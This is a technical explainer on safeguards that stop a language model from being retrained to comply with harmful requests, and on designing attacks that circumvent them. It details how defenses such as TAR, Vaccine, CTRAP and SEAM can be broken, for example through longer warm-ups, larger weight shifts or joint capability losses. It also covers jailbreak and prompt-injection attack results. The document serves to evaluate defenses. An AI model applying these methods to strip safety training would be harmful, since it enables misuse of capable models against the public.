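# Designing defense-aware attacks to test defenses against harmful fine-tuning

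## Harmful fine-tuning, its defenses and the informed attacker

Harmful fine-tuning means further training a safety-trained language model so that it complies with harmful requests. Anyone who can change a model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) can attempt it, and developers allow such changes by publishing the weights or by selling fine-tuning as a service. Since about 2023, researchers have proposed defenses that a developer builds into the model before release, so that later harmful training either fails or ruins the model.

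Testing such a defense means attacking it. A fixed attack uses data, a loss and settings chosen in advance, without regard to the defense. In a defense-aware attack, which much of the literature calls an "adaptive attack", the tester first studies how the defense works and then chooses the retraining procedure accordingly. *One Step to the Side* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) surveyed fifteen defenses and found that researchers had evaluated them largely with fixed attacks. It is therefore unclear whether the defenses stop harmful fine-tuning in general or only the attacks their inventors anticipated. The question has some urgency. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) points out that the best open-weight models trail closed ones by only several months, while developers of closed models warn that their own may be crossing critical capability thresholds.

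### How fine-tuning works

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the text so far. Training compares those probabilities with example texts. The loss is the prediction error: the less probability the model gave to the tokens that really came next, the higher the loss. For a set of examples, each with a system prompt $s_i$, a user message $u_i$ and a desired answer $a_i$, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, write fine-tuning as

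$$\underset{\Delta\theta}{\operatorname{argmin}} \sum_{i} -\log p(a_i \mid [s_i,u_i];\ \theta+\Delta\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ is the starting weights and $\Delta\theta$ is the change training makes to them. The formula's solution is the change that makes the desired answers most probable.

No computer finds that change in one go. Training approaches it in steps, and each step relies on the gradient, a list with one entry per weight that gives how steeply the loss would rise if that weight grew a little. A step moves all the weights a short way in the opposite direction:

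$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta_t)$$

The number $\eta$ is the learning rate. If it is too small, the model hardly changes, and if it is too large, the step overshoots and can damage abilities unrelated to the training data. The gradient describes the loss only near the current weights, so a step that doesn't lower the loss right away may still lead to weights from which later steps can lower it.

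Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a cheaper method, low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original weights alone and trains small additions to them. A model stores its weights in matrices. For a matrix $W_0$ with $d$ rows and $k$ columns, LoRA uses

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

where $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns, and the rank $r$ is much smaller than $d$ or $k$. In GPT-3, where $d$ is as high as 12,288, a rank of one or two proved sufficient. A square matrix of that width holds about 151 million weights; at rank two, $B$ and $A$ together hold about 49,000. $B$ starts at zero, so training begins from exactly the original model. LoRA makes attacks cheaper along with everything else, but it also limits the directions in which the weights can move, and some defenses try to take advantage of that limit.

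### Why a short run can undo safety training

Developers use thousands or millions of examples for safety training. Qi and colleagues largely removed its effect from Llama-2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning them on 10 to 100 harmful examples. Ten were enough for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and fine-tuning on them through OpenAI's own service cost less than $0.20. When tested on 330 harmful instructions in eleven categories, the fine-tuned models complied with requests very different from the training examples. Fine-tuning on ordinary instruction data with no harmful content also weakened safety, though less. Both models are now old, but newer ones are vulnerable too. Hossain and colleagues found at least one highly effective attack for each of the 21 open-weight models in their main comparison.

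The usual explanation is that safety training changes a model's behavior but leaves most of its knowledge in place. Ten examples cannot teach a model chemistry or programming. If it answers harmful questions on many unrelated subjects after training on them, it must already have had the knowledge, and the short run only restored access to it. In Zloczower and colleagues' terms, there is generally a setting of the weights, $\theta^*$, at which the model is both harmful and capable, and ordinary training succeeds whenever a sequence of gradient steps can reach it from the released weights.

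The explanation fits some cases better than others. Qi and colleagues suggest two possible reasons why fine-tuning on harmless data can damage a model's safety, but don't choose between them. The model may forget its safety training as it learns other things, or training it to be helpful may conflict with its tendency to refuse.

### The order of moves

The defender goes first. Starting from a model with weights $\theta$, the developer applies a defense, obtains $\theta_{\text{def}}$ and releases it. The attacker then runs a training procedure $\mathcal{A}$ on the released weights:

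$$\theta_{\text{atk}} = \mathcal{A}(\theta_{\text{def}};\ \mathcal{D}_{\text{atk}},\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{atk}},\ \eta,\ T)$$

The attacker chooses everything after the semicolon (the data, the loss, the learning rate and the duration $T$) and also the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into steps. The defender must fix one set of weights before seeing any of these choices and cannot revise it afterwards, because nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have downloaded. The attacker can read the paper that describes the defense, inspect the weights, and start again from a fresh copy after each attempt.

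No defense can be guaranteed to withstand every possible change to the weights indefinitely, and Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) do not require this in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They compare testing a defense to certifying a safe. A TL-15 rating means that a safe withstands an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for fifteen minutes. A defense's developers can make a similar claim if they state the attack budget (the training steps, data, compute and number of tries allowed to the attacker) and then test the defense against the best attack within that budget. This is still a worst-case standard, because if the model can help with something catastrophic, one determined user who removes the safeguard could do great harm even if the average user fails.

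How much the attacker controls depends on the kind of access. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists four kinds: slipping bad examples into someone else's training data, reading and editing the weights directly, publishing a prepared LoRA adapter for others to download, and uploading data to a fine-tuning service. Direct access to the weights and uploading data to a service matter most for defenses against harmful fine-tuning, and they differ a great deal.

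With open weights, the attacker controls the whole training run. Qi and colleagues note that the developer's monitoring, moderation and access controls no longer apply, so only the safeguards built into the weights remain. In a fine-tuning service, the provider controls the run. *Antibody* (2026), which proposes a defense for this setting, describes a provider that makes a safety-trained model available, trains it on a dataset the user submits, and returns the result. The user can attack only through the dataset. When Qi, Zeng and colleagues attacked GPT-3.5 Turbo in 2023, the only training setting they could change was the number of passes over the data. The provider can also screen the data, although users can disguise some harmful examples well enough to get them through.

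Hossain and colleagues sort defenses by the stage at which they act. Some harden the model before anyone fine-tunes it, others alter the fine-tuning itself, and a third group repairs the model afterwards. The last two require a provider who controls the training, so only the first is available for open-weight models.

This affects what counts as a fair test. Zloczower and colleagues include *Antibody* in their survey and assume an attacker with full access to the weights, whereas *Antibody* assumes a provider with full control over fine-tuning. Breaking *Antibody* by changing the optimizer would show that it is unsuitable for open-weight release, but would not refute its claim to work when the provider controls fine-tuning.

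### When an attack counts as successful

Two quantities describe the outcome of an attack. The harmful loss, $\mathcal{L}_h$, is the model's average prediction error on answers that fulfill harmful requests, so a lower value means a more harmful model. The capability loss, $\mathcal{L}_c$, is its average prediction error on ordinary useful tasks, and a lower value means a more capable model. Zloczower and colleagues require both to end below set thresholds, measured on examples held out from training:

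$$\mathcal{L}_h(\theta_{\text{atk}}) \le \tau_h \quad\text{and}\quad \mathcal{L}_c(\theta_{\text{atk}}) \le \tau_c$$

This is the joint success condition. The second half is needed because a model that agrees to everything but can no longer write a coherent paragraph is of little use to a criminal. It also gives the defender a second way to stop an attack, since the attack fails if either half is not met.

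Hossain and colleagues apply the same idea to test scores instead of losses. For each model and attack, they search over many training settings and report the most harmful result among those that lower the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, by no more than 10%. They concede that real attackers may not always need to preserve capability; they impose the limit mainly so that a high harmfulness score reflects a genuine danger. When they relaxed the limit to 20%, measured harmfulness rose, especially for two small models (Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B). A finding that an attack failed may therefore depend on the limit the evaluator chose, and a report that omits the limit is hard to interpret.

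### Anchoring and self-destruction

The two halves of the joint success condition correspond to the two strategies that Zloczower and colleagues find among the fifteen defenses.

Twelve of the fifteen are anchoring defenses, which are meant to stop training from lowering harmful loss. Any of three conditions would achieve this:

$$\|g\| \approx 0, \qquad g\cdot(\theta^*-\theta_{\text{def}}) \ge 0, \qquad \mathcal{L}_h(\theta_k) > \tau_h$$

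Here $g$ is the gradient of the harmful loss at the released weights, and $\theta_k$ is the model after $k$ steps of the attack. Under the first condition, the harmful gradient is close to zero, so a training step barely moves the model. Under the second, the gradient's component in the direction from the released weights to $\theta^*$, the weights the attacker wants to reach, is positive or zero. Training moves against the gradient, so each step moves the model away from $\theta^*$, or sideways if the component is exactly zero. Under the third, the harmful loss is still above the threshold after $k$ training steps.

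The other three are self-destruction defenses. They let harmful loss fall and are meant to make harmful training ruin the model's general capability on the way:

$$\mathcal{L}_c(\theta_{\text{atk}}) \gg \tau_c \quad\text{although}\quad \mathcal{L}_h(\theta_{\text{atk}}) \le \tau_h$$

If this works, the attacker gets a model that no longer refuses and is no longer good for anything.

### Four loss templates

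The strategies describe what should happen to the attacker. A developer also needs a loss to train the defense, and Zloczower and colleagues reduce the losses of the fifteen methods to four templates. All four build on an ordinary alignment loss, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} = \mathcal{L}_s + \mathcal{L}_c$, where $\mathcal{L}_s$ is low when the model refuses harmful requests and $\mathcal{L}_c$ is the capability loss. The Greek letters in front of the other terms are their weights.

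The robust-region template looks for weights at which the model stays safe even under the worst small disturbance $\delta$ from an allowed set $\Delta$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{def}} = \max_{\delta\in\Delta}\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}(\theta+\delta) + \lambda\mathcal{L}_c(\theta)$$

Vaccine, for instance, disturbs the model's hidden states (the intermediate values it computes between input and output) during safety training, so that the model stays safe if harmful fine-tuning later shifts those states.

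The template for removal of harmful information tries to leave the attacker nothing to work with:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{def}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}(\theta) + \alpha R_{\text{purge}}(\theta) - \beta\mathcal{L}_h(\theta)$$

Training minimizes the whole expression, so the minus sign makes it increase the harmful loss. $R_{\text{purge}}$ penalizes useful structure in the model's hidden states on harmful inputs from the dataset $\mathcal{D}_h$. In RepNoise, it pushes those states toward random noise.

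Simulated-attack defenses run an imitation of the attacker's training, arrive at weights $\theta'$, and penalize whatever the defender does not want to find there:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{def}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}(\theta) + \lambda R(\theta'), \qquad \theta' = \text{SimAttack}(\theta;\mathcal{D}_h)$$

Booster simulates a single step of fixed length $\alpha$ and penalizes the resulting fall in harmful loss. A first-order approximation makes its effect plain. A step of length $\alpha$ straight down the harmful gradient lowers the loss by about $\alpha$ times the gradient's size, so

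$$\mathcal{L}_h(\theta)-\mathcal{L}_h(\theta') \approx \alpha\,\|\nabla\mathcal{L}_h(\theta)\|$$

Booster thus comes close to penalizing the size of the harmful gradient at the released weights, which is the first of the three anchoring conditions. CTRAP uses the same template to make the model self-destruct. It simulates a harmful step and trains the model so that, after such a step, it would answer ordinary inputs with a fixed error token.

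The coupling template ties harmful progress to loss of capability without simulating an attack:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{def}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{couple}}(\theta;\mathcal{D}_c,\mathcal{D}_h) + \mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}(\theta)$$

where $\mathcal{D}_c$ holds ordinary, benign examples. SEAM does this by turning the harmful and the benign gradient in opposite directions. A small step down the harmful gradient changes capability loss by about $-\eta\langle\nabla\mathcal{L}_c,\nabla\mathcal{L}_h\rangle$. When the two gradients oppose each other the inner product is negative, the change is positive, and the model gets worse at ordinary tasks as it gets more harmful.

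| Defense | Year | Strategy | Template | What the defense does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine | 2024 | Anchoring | Robust region | Disturbs hidden states at every layer during safety training |
| T-Vaccine | 2025 | Anchoring | Robust region | Does the same, but only in layers with strong harmful gradients |
| VAA | 2025 | Anchoring | Robust region | Gives more weight to safety examples that the model forgets in a trial harmful run |
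| SAM-unlearning | 2025 | Anchoring | Robust region | Trains harmful material out of the model and seeks a flat stretch of the loss |
| LoX | 2025 | Anchoring | Robust region | Amplifies the main directions of the safety-training update, with no further training |
| RepNoise | 2024 | Anchoring | Removal | Pushes hidden states on harmful inputs toward noise |
| KT-IPA | 2025 | Anchoring | Removal, simulated attack | Maps harmful hidden states to random targets, then trains against sampled attacks |
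| Booster | 2024 | Anchoring | Simulated attack | Penalizes the fall in harmful loss after one step |
| *Antibody* | 2026 | Anchoring | Robust region, simulated attack | Flattens the harmful loss and keeps refusal likely after one harmful step |
| AntiDote | 2026 | Anchoring | Simulated attack | Trains against LoRA additions that a second network generates |
| MLAC | 2023 | Anchoring | Simulated attack | Keeps harmful loss high along a run of several steps |
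| TAR | 2024 | Anchoring | Simulated attack | Trains for uncertainty or refusal on harmful prompts along many-step attacks |
| CTRAP | 2025 | Self-destruction | Simulated attack | Makes the model output an error token on ordinary inputs after a harmful step |
| SEAM | 2025 | Self-destruction | Coupling | Opposes the harmful and benign gradients |
| SDD | 2025 | Self-destruction | Coupling | Trains the model to give fluent but irrelevant answers to harmful prompts |

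Some defenses don't fit neatly into one template. Zloczower and colleagues classify AntiDote under the robust region in one place and under the simulated attack in another, and LoX has no training loss, so it fits its template only by analogy. The table also sorts defenses by what they were designed to do, which may differ from what they actually do.

Each formula imposes its property only at the released weights, in a region around them, or along a path that the defender expects the attacker to take. Zloczower and colleagues exploit this gap with attacks that jump out of the protected region or train for harmfulness and capability together. Such attacks may still fail, because weights that are both harmful and capable might lie too far away to reach within a realistic budget. Only an experiment can settle whether they do.

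### How researchers measure the result

Training uses losses, but most experiments score the model's answers because people worry about the text it writes. BeaverTails is a public collection of prompts and answers labeled safe or unsafe. Researchers take harmful training examples from one part of it and test prompts from another; the test part has 18,189 unsafe prompts. A separate program scores the model's answers, and this program varies between experiments. Qi and colleagues follow the RepNoise evaluation and average a harmfulness score between 0 and 1. Zloczower and colleagues use a yes-or-no classifier in some experiments and the StrongREJECT judge in others. "BeaverTails scores" from different papers may therefore be different measurements.

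StrongREJECT is a benchmark whose judge also rates answers from 0 to 1, based on whether they comply and how specific and convincing they are. In the version that Zloczower and colleagues use, the judge assigns probabilities to five grades worth 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and the score is the probability-weighted average. An average of 0.5 over many prompts could mean that the model complied fully with half of them or halfheartedly with all of them, which are different failures. Scores from the common judges also don't match closely. Hossain and colleagues report that rises in the StrongREJECT score correlate with rises on three other safety benchmarks, with correlations between 0.54 and 0.71.

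WMDP-Bio is meant to measure hazardous knowledge. It is the biological part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of multiple-choice questions on biological, chemical and cyber weapons. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%. The benchmark suits defenses such as the main version of TAR, which try to remove hazardous knowledge from the model and aim for a score near chance. A model can know the answers but refuse every dangerous request, or comply without having the knowledge, so a good result on WMDP-Bio does not imply a good result on BeaverTails, or the reverse. Qi and colleagues also observed that WMDP accuracy is sometimes uncorrelated with whether a model has actually lost the knowledge.

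Researchers measure capability with general tests such as MMLU-Pro. One test can serve as a rough proxy for several, at least when losses are large. Hossain and colleagues found that when an attack lowered a model's MMLU-Pro score by 10% or more, its scores on tests of instruction following, conversation, mathematics and coding showed an equally large drop in 79 to 89% of cases.

These scores mean little without an undefended control, which is the same model without the defense, attacked in the same way. If a defended model has a StrongREJECT score of 0.3 after an attack, the defense may have worked or the attack may have been weak, and comparing the score with the control's shows which.

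## Deriving an attack from a defense's assumptions

To build a defense-aware attack, an evaluator can look in the defense's design for assumptions about the attacker that a real attacker can violate. Researchers developed this method on image classifiers years before anyone proposed a defense against harmful fine-tuning.

### Image defenses that only hid the gradient

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a model misclassifies it. To make one from an image, an attacker keeps the model's weights fixed and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which gives the effect of each pixel on the loss. The attacker then repeatedly adjusts the pixels to raise the loss, while keeping the overall change too small to notice. This usually produces a misclassified image within a few hundred steps. The procedure can fail against a defense either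 because no such image exists near the original or because many exist but the gradient doesn't lead to them.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defenses from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine were said to withstand an attacker with full access to the model, and none had a mathematical proof. Seven depended on unusable gradients. The researchers broke six of those completely and one partly, while staying within the limits that each defense's paper had set for the attacker.

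They found three ways in which a gradient becomes unusable, and each suggested its own remedy:

- Some defenses contain an operation with no useful derivative, such as rounding. The attacker runs the operation as usual but substitutes a smooth approximation when computing the gradient.
- Others add randomness, so that a gradient from a single run is misleading. Averaging over many runs gives a usable one.
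- In very deep computations, the gradient shrinks to almost nothing or grows out of control. Here the attacker rewrites the problem in different variables, in which the gradient behaves.

One of the nine, thermometer encoding, replaced each pixel value with a string of ones and zeros. Its inventors reported 50% accuracy under attack. Athalye and colleagues attacked it using a smooth approximation of the encoding and reduced accuracy to 0% at the same level of distortion, no better than an ordinary model. The inventors had also reported 80% accuracy when they combined the encoding with adversarial training, which trains the model on attacked images. The new attack reduced this to 30%, while a model with adversarial training alone kept about 50%. Attacking the model without the encoding was necessary to show that the encoding had made the combined defense weaker.

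In the original results, attack images made on a different model lowered accuracy to 67%, while the attack with full access to the defended model left it at 80%. This was a warning sign, because more access should never make an attacker less successful. The full-access attack must have been getting stuck. Athalye and colleagues list similar signs, such as a one-step attack beating a many-step one, or an attacker doing no better when allowed to make larger changes.

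### Why calling a test adaptive is not enough

Almost no defense papers in 2017 reported an adaptive attack, but by 2020 nearly all did. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) examined whether the defenses had improved too. It tested thirteen defenses from ICLR and two other leading conferences, chosen to illustrate different ideas, and circumvented all of them. In most cases, the attacks reduced accuracy to that of an undefended model.

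A common mistake was to reuse an attack that had broken an earlier defense without considering what kind of attack the new defense required. Tramèr and colleagues instead read each paper for reasons the defense might fail, studied the code, and wrote down their hypotheses. They then built a loss that gradient descent could optimize, chose an optimizer, ran the attack, and revised it based on what went wrong. They needed no new techniques, and their attacks were consistently simpler than those in the original papers. They added complexity only when a simple attack had failed, because it is easier to diagnose why a simple attack fails.

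Two of their findings apply to retraining almost unchanged. First, many evaluations used a loss that was a poor proxy for success, so even a perfect optimizer could have minimized it without producing a working attack. Harmful loss has the same flaw because it covers only half of the joint success condition. Second, adversarial training against a weak attack gives little protection against a strong one, which is a direct concern for every simulated-attack defense.

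### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

Researchers working on language models mostly did not apply this lesson. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) found that researchers were mostly testing new defenses on fixed collections of known attack prompts, or with generic search methods and little computing power. They attacked twelve defenses against jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its own rules) and prompt injections (hostile instructions hidden in material that the model processes). They used gradient methods, reinforcement learning, an evolutionary search and a contest with more than 500 human participants, choosing the approach that seemed most likely to work against each defense. Most of the defenses had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.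 The attack success rate against MetaSecAlign, which trains a model to resist injected instructions, rose from 2% on a fixed test to 96% under the new attacks.

An informed attack may succeed through persistence as well as through knowledge of the defense, and results against MELON allow a rough estimate of how much each contributes. MELON runs the model a second time on a harmless summarizing task and raises an alarm if the model makes the same tool calls in both runs. An evolutionary search succeeded 76% of the time with no information about MELON and 95% of the time with full knowledge of its design. Most of the success therefore came from persistence, and knowledge added 19 percentage points. This is a single defense on a single model, but it suggests that evaluators should not attribute all of a well-funded informed attack's success to its knowledge of the defense.

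Attacks on prompts and images change a model's input, whereas harmful fine-tuning changes its weights. Fine-tuning can damage the model, so the evaluator must also check its capability. Image attackers must keep their changes small, while an attacker who has downloaded the weights can change them as much as the attack budget allows. The failure of defenses against prompt and image attacks therefore does not prove that defenses against harmful fine-tuning are weak, but the same way of testing defenses applies.

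### From a claim to an attack

For an attack on weights, the method has four steps. Work by Qi and colleagues on TAR, the defense that trains against simulated multi-step attacks, illustrates them.

The evaluator needs to state which outcome the defense is meant to prevent, against which kinds of attack, and for how long. For example, TAR's main version was claimed to keep a model's accuracy on hazardous biology questions close to chance through up to 5,000 fine-tuning steps. A vaguer claim, such as "resistant to tampering", is too indefinite for an attack to refute.

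The obvious place to look for a defense's assumptions is its training objective. In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) find the limits of the loss templates in things like the size of a disturbance, the length of a simulated run or the loss that the simulated attacker minimizes.

A defense's objective describes what its designers intended, but the defense may work by some other means. TAR's objective is to keep the model maximally uncertain about hazardous material after an attack. When Qi and colleagues plotted attacks that had failed against TAR, they saw the gradient explode in the first few steps and the loss rise sharply with it. They suspected that the oversized updates were wrecking the model before it could learn anything. If so, the protection depended on the attacker starting with large steps, a condition that isn't part of the objective.

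To address the early spike, Qi and colleagues used a longer learning-rate warm-up, so that training began with small steps, and then let the step size decay. The spike largely disappeared, the loss fell smoothly, and the model recovered most of its accuracy on the hazardous questions much more consistently than before.

They changed both the warm-up and the decay, so the final accuracy cannot show how much each contributed. The curves help separate the two effects, because the decay began only after the warm-up had ended and could not have prevented a spike in the first few steps.

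**Check with a control.** A changed attack may succeed because it avoids the defense, or simply because it is a better attack on any model. To tell these apart, the evaluator runs the old and the new attack on both the defended model and the undefended control. If $H(m,a)$ is the harmfulness of model $m$ after attack $a$, the protection that remains under that attack is

$$G(a) = H(\text{undefended},a) - H(\text{defended},a)$$

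Suppose the fixed attack leaves the control at 0.7 and the defended model at 0.2, so $G = 0.5$. If the changed attack brings them to 0.75 and 0.70, $G falls to 0.05$, and the changed attack has got around the defense. If it brings them to 0.9 and 0.4, $G$ is still 0.5, so the new attack is stronger but the defense protects as much as before.

This comparison is unreliable when the control already scores close to the maximum under the fixed attack, because its score can barely rise and any stronger attack will narrow the gap. In that case, the evaluator can put the same extra effort into a change unrelated to the suspected assumption, or measure the mechanism directly, as Qi and colleagues did with gradient size.

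The control matters more for explaining why a defense broke than for showing that it did. If an attack within the stated budget produces a model that is both harmful and capable, the defense has failed to meet its claim, whatever the reason. The reason matters for repairing the defense or identifying other defenses with the same weakness.

### Which freedom answers which assumption

Five assumptions recur across defenses, and four of them appear in the loss templates of the previous section. The fifth, high curvature, belongs to defenses that try to slow training directly. Curvature is the rate at which the gradient changes as the weights move, and where it is high, training is stable only with tiny steps. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) proposes SpecDef, which makes a model very slow to train by greatly enlarging selected components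 of its weight matrices, and inserts extra layers to keep its output unchanged. The paper also attacks SpecDef and proves that an attacker with enough knowledge can restore fast training, with overhead that grows only linearly with the size of the model.

| Assumption about the attacker | Where it enters the defense | Examples | What the attacker can do instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weights or hidden states will change only a little | The set $\Delta$ of allowed disturbances | Vaccine, VAA, SAM-unlearning | Move further than the set covers |
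| Training will follow one simulated schedule | The imitation attack that produces $\theta'$ | Booster, MLAC, TAR | Change the step sizes, optimizer, order of data or duration |
| The important layers or directions are known | The choice of what to strengthen | T-Vaccine, LoX | Train through layers or directions that the defense left alone |
| The attacker will minimize harmful loss alone | $\mathcal{L}_h$ as the attacker's only objective | CTRAP, SEAM, SDD | Minimize $\mathcal{L}_h + \lambda\mathcal{L}_c$ |
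| High curvature will force tiny steps | The form in which the developer releases the weights | SpecDef | Rewrite the weights in an equivalent form that is easier to train |

The last column contains hypotheses to test, because a departure from the expected attack can also ruin the model. Many defenses belong in more than one row. CTRAP, for example, depends on both the schedule and the loss, so an evaluator who changes both at once may break it without learning which assumption failed.

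Users of a fine-tuning service lack most of these options, but they can still mix ordinary examples into the data they upload, which has much the same effect as adding a capability loss to the objective.

### Three grades of attack

Papers use the word "adaptive" for tests that took very different amounts of thought. These tests can usefully be sorted into three grades by how the tester arrived at the attack.

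**Routine variation** covers the differences that arise whenever two people run the same experiment, such as another random seed, another standard training program or a slightly different setting. It requires no knowledge of the defense, yet Qi and colleagues broke both RepNoise and TAR with it. In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower and colleagues changed only how long the attack ran, to rule out a cleverer attack as the explanation. All 72 of their defended runs ended with a more harmful model than they began with, although one defense, VAA, kept harmfulness low throughout on one of the four models.

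**Wider search** means trying many settings systematically, still without asking why the defense works. Rosati and colleagues retrained defended versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on hazardous biology at five learning rates. Anyone who tested only the lowest rate would have overestimated two of the defenses, TAR and RepNoise. With TAR, accuracy on WMDP-Bio was only 31% after 510 steps at the lowest rate, but reached 61% in about 126 steps at the next rate up. The difference in accuracy was smaller for RepNoise, with 47% after 510 steps at the lowest rate and 63% after 40 steps at the next.

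A search for attacks can also be narrower than the number of attacks suggests. TAR's evaluation used 28 "adversaries", but 20 of them applied the same kind of fine-tuning to the same dataset with different settings. Only two used LoRA, and those two broke the defense.

**A mechanism-derived attack** starts from an explanation of why the defense works and changes what that explanation identifies. The longer warm-up against TAR is an example. The grade describes the reasoning behind an attack, not its settings, which a search could also have found by luck. TAR's original tests included a short warm-up, and that attack still failed some of the time when Qi and colleagues reran it. Without the plot of the exploding gradient, researchers had no particular reason to try a longer warm-up.

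A failed attack is also more informative if it was derived from the defense's mechanism. A search over settings may fail only because the right setting lies outside the range. But if an attack on the supposed weak point fails even though measurements confirm that it removed the obstacle, the evaluator learns that the defense doesn't depend on that obstacle alone. Neither result proves the defense secure because, as Nasr and colleagues put it, an evaluation can at most fail to prove that the defense is broken.

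Developers of defenses have begun to run such tests themselves. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) proposes a defense called PATCHER and tests it against four categories of "adaptive" attack, including changes to the fine-tuning settings and to the loss. A changed loss could belong to any of the three grades, depending on how the tester chose it. The paper also suggests that a future version could train against simulated attackers with other learning rates and optimizers, so a mechanism-derived attack on PATCHER should change those settings first.

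### Whether a tailored attack proves anything general

A developer whose defense has just failed might object that the attack was tailored to exploit a peculiarity of that one method. If so, the result is little evidence about other defenses, and perhaps little evidence about whether this one would stop the ordinary attackers it was meant to stop.

Tramèr and colleagues found that no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defenses they studied, and concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. Starting fine-tuning with small steps defeats TAR because TAR makes the first steps unstable. Against a defense that shrinks the gradient, making the first steps even smaller could weaken the attack. A benchmark that used the TAR attack against every defense would repeat the mistake of researchers who reused old attacks to test defenses for image models.

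The developers claimed that no attack within certain limits would succeed against their defense, so a single success within those limits refutes the claim, even if the attack doesn't work on other defenses. Stopping ordinary attackers doesn't help much, because one person who succeeds can upload the retrained model for everyone else.

Defenses with different mechanisms can also be vulnerable to the same attack. Zloczower and colleagues tested six defenses with an attack that minimized harmful loss and capability loss together, without tuning it for any of them. The share of harmful answers rose for every defense, by 0.20 to 0.74. This is good evidence that attacks can transfer between defenses, but weaker evidence about why, because they measured each rise from the defended model before the attack. These figures alone do not show how much the share would have risen under an attack on harmful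 loss alone. For Vaccine on Qwen3-8B, they tracked harmful loss under both attacks, and it ended at 1.74 with the combined objective and 1.93 with harmful loss alone. For VAA on the same model, the average rise of 0.24 had a standard deviation of 0.29 across three runs, so that result is close to uninformative.

The image research counts against a more worrying version of the objection, that a sufficiently determined tester can break anything and so breaking a defense tells us nothing about its quality. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defenses, and their attacks did not disprove the claims made for the two that did not rely on unusable gradients. One of these was plain adversarial training, and a model trained this way still classified 47% of attacked images correctly. This protection is modest, but its inventors had claimed no more, and they had already checked their results for signs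 of a stuck attack.

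## Leaving the region the defense protects

Several defenses against harmful fine-tuning borrow adversarial training from image research. They train a language model to stay safe when its weights or hidden states change by up to a set amount. An attacker who fine-tunes the model can change them by more than that.

### Training against the worst small change

In *Vaccine*, Huang, Hu and Liu (2024) fine-tuned a safety-trained Llama-2-7B on data with different shares of harmful examples and compared its hidden states on the safety-training examples before and after. The more harmful data they used, the further the hidden states moved. They call this movement "harmful embedding drift" and suspected that it makes the model stop refusing. Their evidence is that drift and harmfulness rise together, which does not establish that one causes the other.

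It is at least clear how fine-tuning produces the drift. If a layer multiplies its input $x$ by a matrix $W$, and training adds $\Delta W$ to the matrix, the output moves by $\epsilon = \Delta W x$. Vaccine adds shifts like this on purpose during safety training, and trains the model to refuse in spite of them:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\|\epsilon\|\le\rho}\ \mathcal{L}_s(\theta,\epsilon)$$

$\epsilon$ contains the shifts at every layer, $\rho$ is the limit on their total size, and $\mathcal{L}_s$ is the prediction error on safe answers to harmful prompts. The inner maximization searches for the shift that damages refusal most, and the outer minimization adjusts the weights to withstand it.

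Nobody can try every possible shift, so Vaccine approximates the loss near the current hidden states by a straight line, $\mathcal{L}_s(\theta,0)+\epsilon\cdot\nabla_e\mathcal{L}_s$, where $\nabla_e$ is the gradient with respect to the hidden states. Among shifts of length $\rho$, the one that points along the gradient raises this line the most:

$$\epsilon^* = \rho\,\frac{\nabla_e\mathcal{L}_s}{\|\nabla_e\mathcal{L}_s\|}, \qquad \max_{\|\epsilon\|\le\rho}\mathcal{L}_s(\theta,\epsilon) \approx \mathcal{L}_s(\theta,0)+\rho\,\|\nabla_e\mathcal{L}_s\|$$

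Vaccine trains the model to refuse and to keep refusing under small shifts. Each training step needs one pass through the model to find the shift and another to update the weights, which roughly doubles the training time.

Other defenses change what they disturb or how they choose the examples. *Targeted Vaccine* (2024) proposes T-Vaccine, which disturbs only selected layers to save memory. SAM-unlearning tries to remove harmful knowledge while using sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), a general technique that applies the same kind of inner maximization to the weights.

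VAA also disturbs the weights, but it gives special attention to the safety examples that a model forgets most easily. Chen, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability-Aware Alignment*, fine-tuned a safety-trained model and recorded which prompts from its safety data it began to answer harmfully. When 10 or 20% of the fine-tuning data was harmful, the model forgot about twice as many prompts as when none was, and many of the same prompts appeared each time. VAA therefore performs a trial harmful run, divides the safety data into a vulnerable and an invulnerable group, and trains on

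$$f_i(\theta) = (1-\lambda)\,\ell_i(\theta)+\lambda\,\ell_i(\theta+\epsilon_i), \qquad \epsilon_i = \alpha\,\frac{\nabla\ell_i(\theta)}{\|\nabla\ell_i(\theta)\|}$$

where $\ell_i$ is the safety loss on group $i$. The weight $\lambda$ grows from 0 to 1 during training, so the model learns to refuse before it learns to refuse under disturbance. At each step VAA is more likely to draw examples from the group with the higher $f_i$. This spreads the protection more evenly over the safety data, but the length of the disturbance, $\alpha$, is still fixed in advance.

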